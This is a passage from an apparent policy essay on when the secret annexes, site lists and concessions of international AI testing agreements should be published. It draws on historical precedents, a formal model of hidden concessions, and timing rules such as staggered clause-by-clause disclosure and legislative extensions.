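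The power threshold in State A's annex should be public for the same reasons, and so that the two governments cannot quietly raise it to excuse a violation.

Site lists have precedents in arms control. The analyst Jim Walsh claimed that "every nuclear agreement has had confidential annexes", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Jim Walsh Quoted in Foreign Policy Magazine on Iran Deal* (2016). He added that nobody had released the text of the 2003 agreement in which Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. His claim is sweeping, and even if it is true, it does not show that all those annexes had to be secret.

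How much a list reveals depends on the country. In a state with a free press and civilian data centres, local newspapers and planning records will already have revealed most large sites, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off should be mild. State A could probably publish most of its 22 entries. State B might run its data centres inside military bases and control the press, so publishing its 18 entries would reveal far more. An agreement that required equal secrecy for both lists would therefore withhold many State A addresses that anyone could find with a search engine.

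Political concessions are the parts of an agreement that governments may most want to hide and that voters have the strongest claim to see. Malis and Smith (2021) modelled a leader who makes concessions to a foreign power in return for a diplomatic visit, which helps the leader against a challenger at home. The trade would not work if the challenger could watch the talks. It becomes possible when talks are closed, because the challenger sees the visit but only sometimes learns what the leader conceded. In the model, such trades always benefit the foreign power.

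A summit on AI creates a similar temptation. A president who wanted to announce a success could concede more than the agreement was worth, and the public would see only the announcement. The example of Turkey shows that a hidden concession can be worth making in an emergency. But negotiations over testing and data centres take months, and a government that cannot defend its concessions in that time should doubt that the agreement is a good one.

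### Setting a date for publication

An end date makes secrecy easier to justify, because it limits how long voters have to trust the overseers. Pozen regards delayed disclosure as second best in theory, since the public learns of a decision too late to influence it, but it may be the best option available in practice. A later government can still change a policy that is in force, and voters can punish the people who adopted it.

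Without a firm date for disclosure, a government can delay it almost indefinitely. Under a French constitutional law of 1875, the president had to inform parliament of treaties as soon as the interest and safety of the state allowed. The government decided when to do so, and kept the terms of its alliance with Russia secret from the 1890s until 1918. Donaldson records that before the First World War, the lower house voted 372 to 146 against a demand to revise the clause.

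American rules have been more precise. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information required officials to set a date for releasing each secret, normally within 10 years and at most 25. Agencies could keep some records secret for longer, including those whose release would seriously harm relations with a foreign government. That exception covers many international agreements, so the negotiators of an AI agreement should get the partner's consent to publication before they sign.

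Ten years is also too long for most AI secrets. By then, the president who signed an agreement would have left office, and the models it covered would probably be obsolete. Suppose State A holds elections every four years and is equally likely to sign an agreement at any point between them. With a one-year delay, voters would have a 75 per cent chance of seeing the text before the next election. A two-year delay would reduce that to 50 per cent, and a delay of four years or more to zero. To discourage ministers from waiting until just before an election to sign, the law could require them to publish any concession at least two months before the vote, unless a cross-party committee agreed to postpone publication.

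Different parts of the annex should have different publication dates. If none of it could be published until its most sensitive page was safe to release, a list of military sites could keep a trade concession hidden for decades. The parties could set a date for each clause when they sign. The kind of hash tree described earlier would then let readers check that each newly published clause belonged to the original text.

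Officials will sometimes have good reasons to postpone a publication date, for example if a test question is still in use or a site has taken on a new military role. The law should make publication automatic unless the legislature votes for an extension, which should be public and last no more than a year or two. If the executive could renew the secrecy on its own, it would probably do so whenever publication was embarrassing.

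A sunset date can also apply to the agreement itself. If the testing agreement lapsed after three years, State A's government would have to return to the legislature to renew it, and legislators could demand the publication of older clauses in exchange for their votes. They would have more influence than at the first vote, because they would have three years of compliance reports and the government would have a working programme to lose. But State B might invest little in an agreement that could soon end, or use each renewal to ask for new concessions.

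Strict disclosure dates may also lead governments to write less down. Leaders who knew that a side letter would become public within two years could make the same promise in conversation, as the Kennedy brothers did, and leave no text to publish. A legislature can reduce that risk by requiring officials to record oral promises and by letting promises stay secret longer if officials report them at once. For example, a promise reported to a committee within a week might stay secret for two years, while an unreported one would become public as soon as the committee discovered it.
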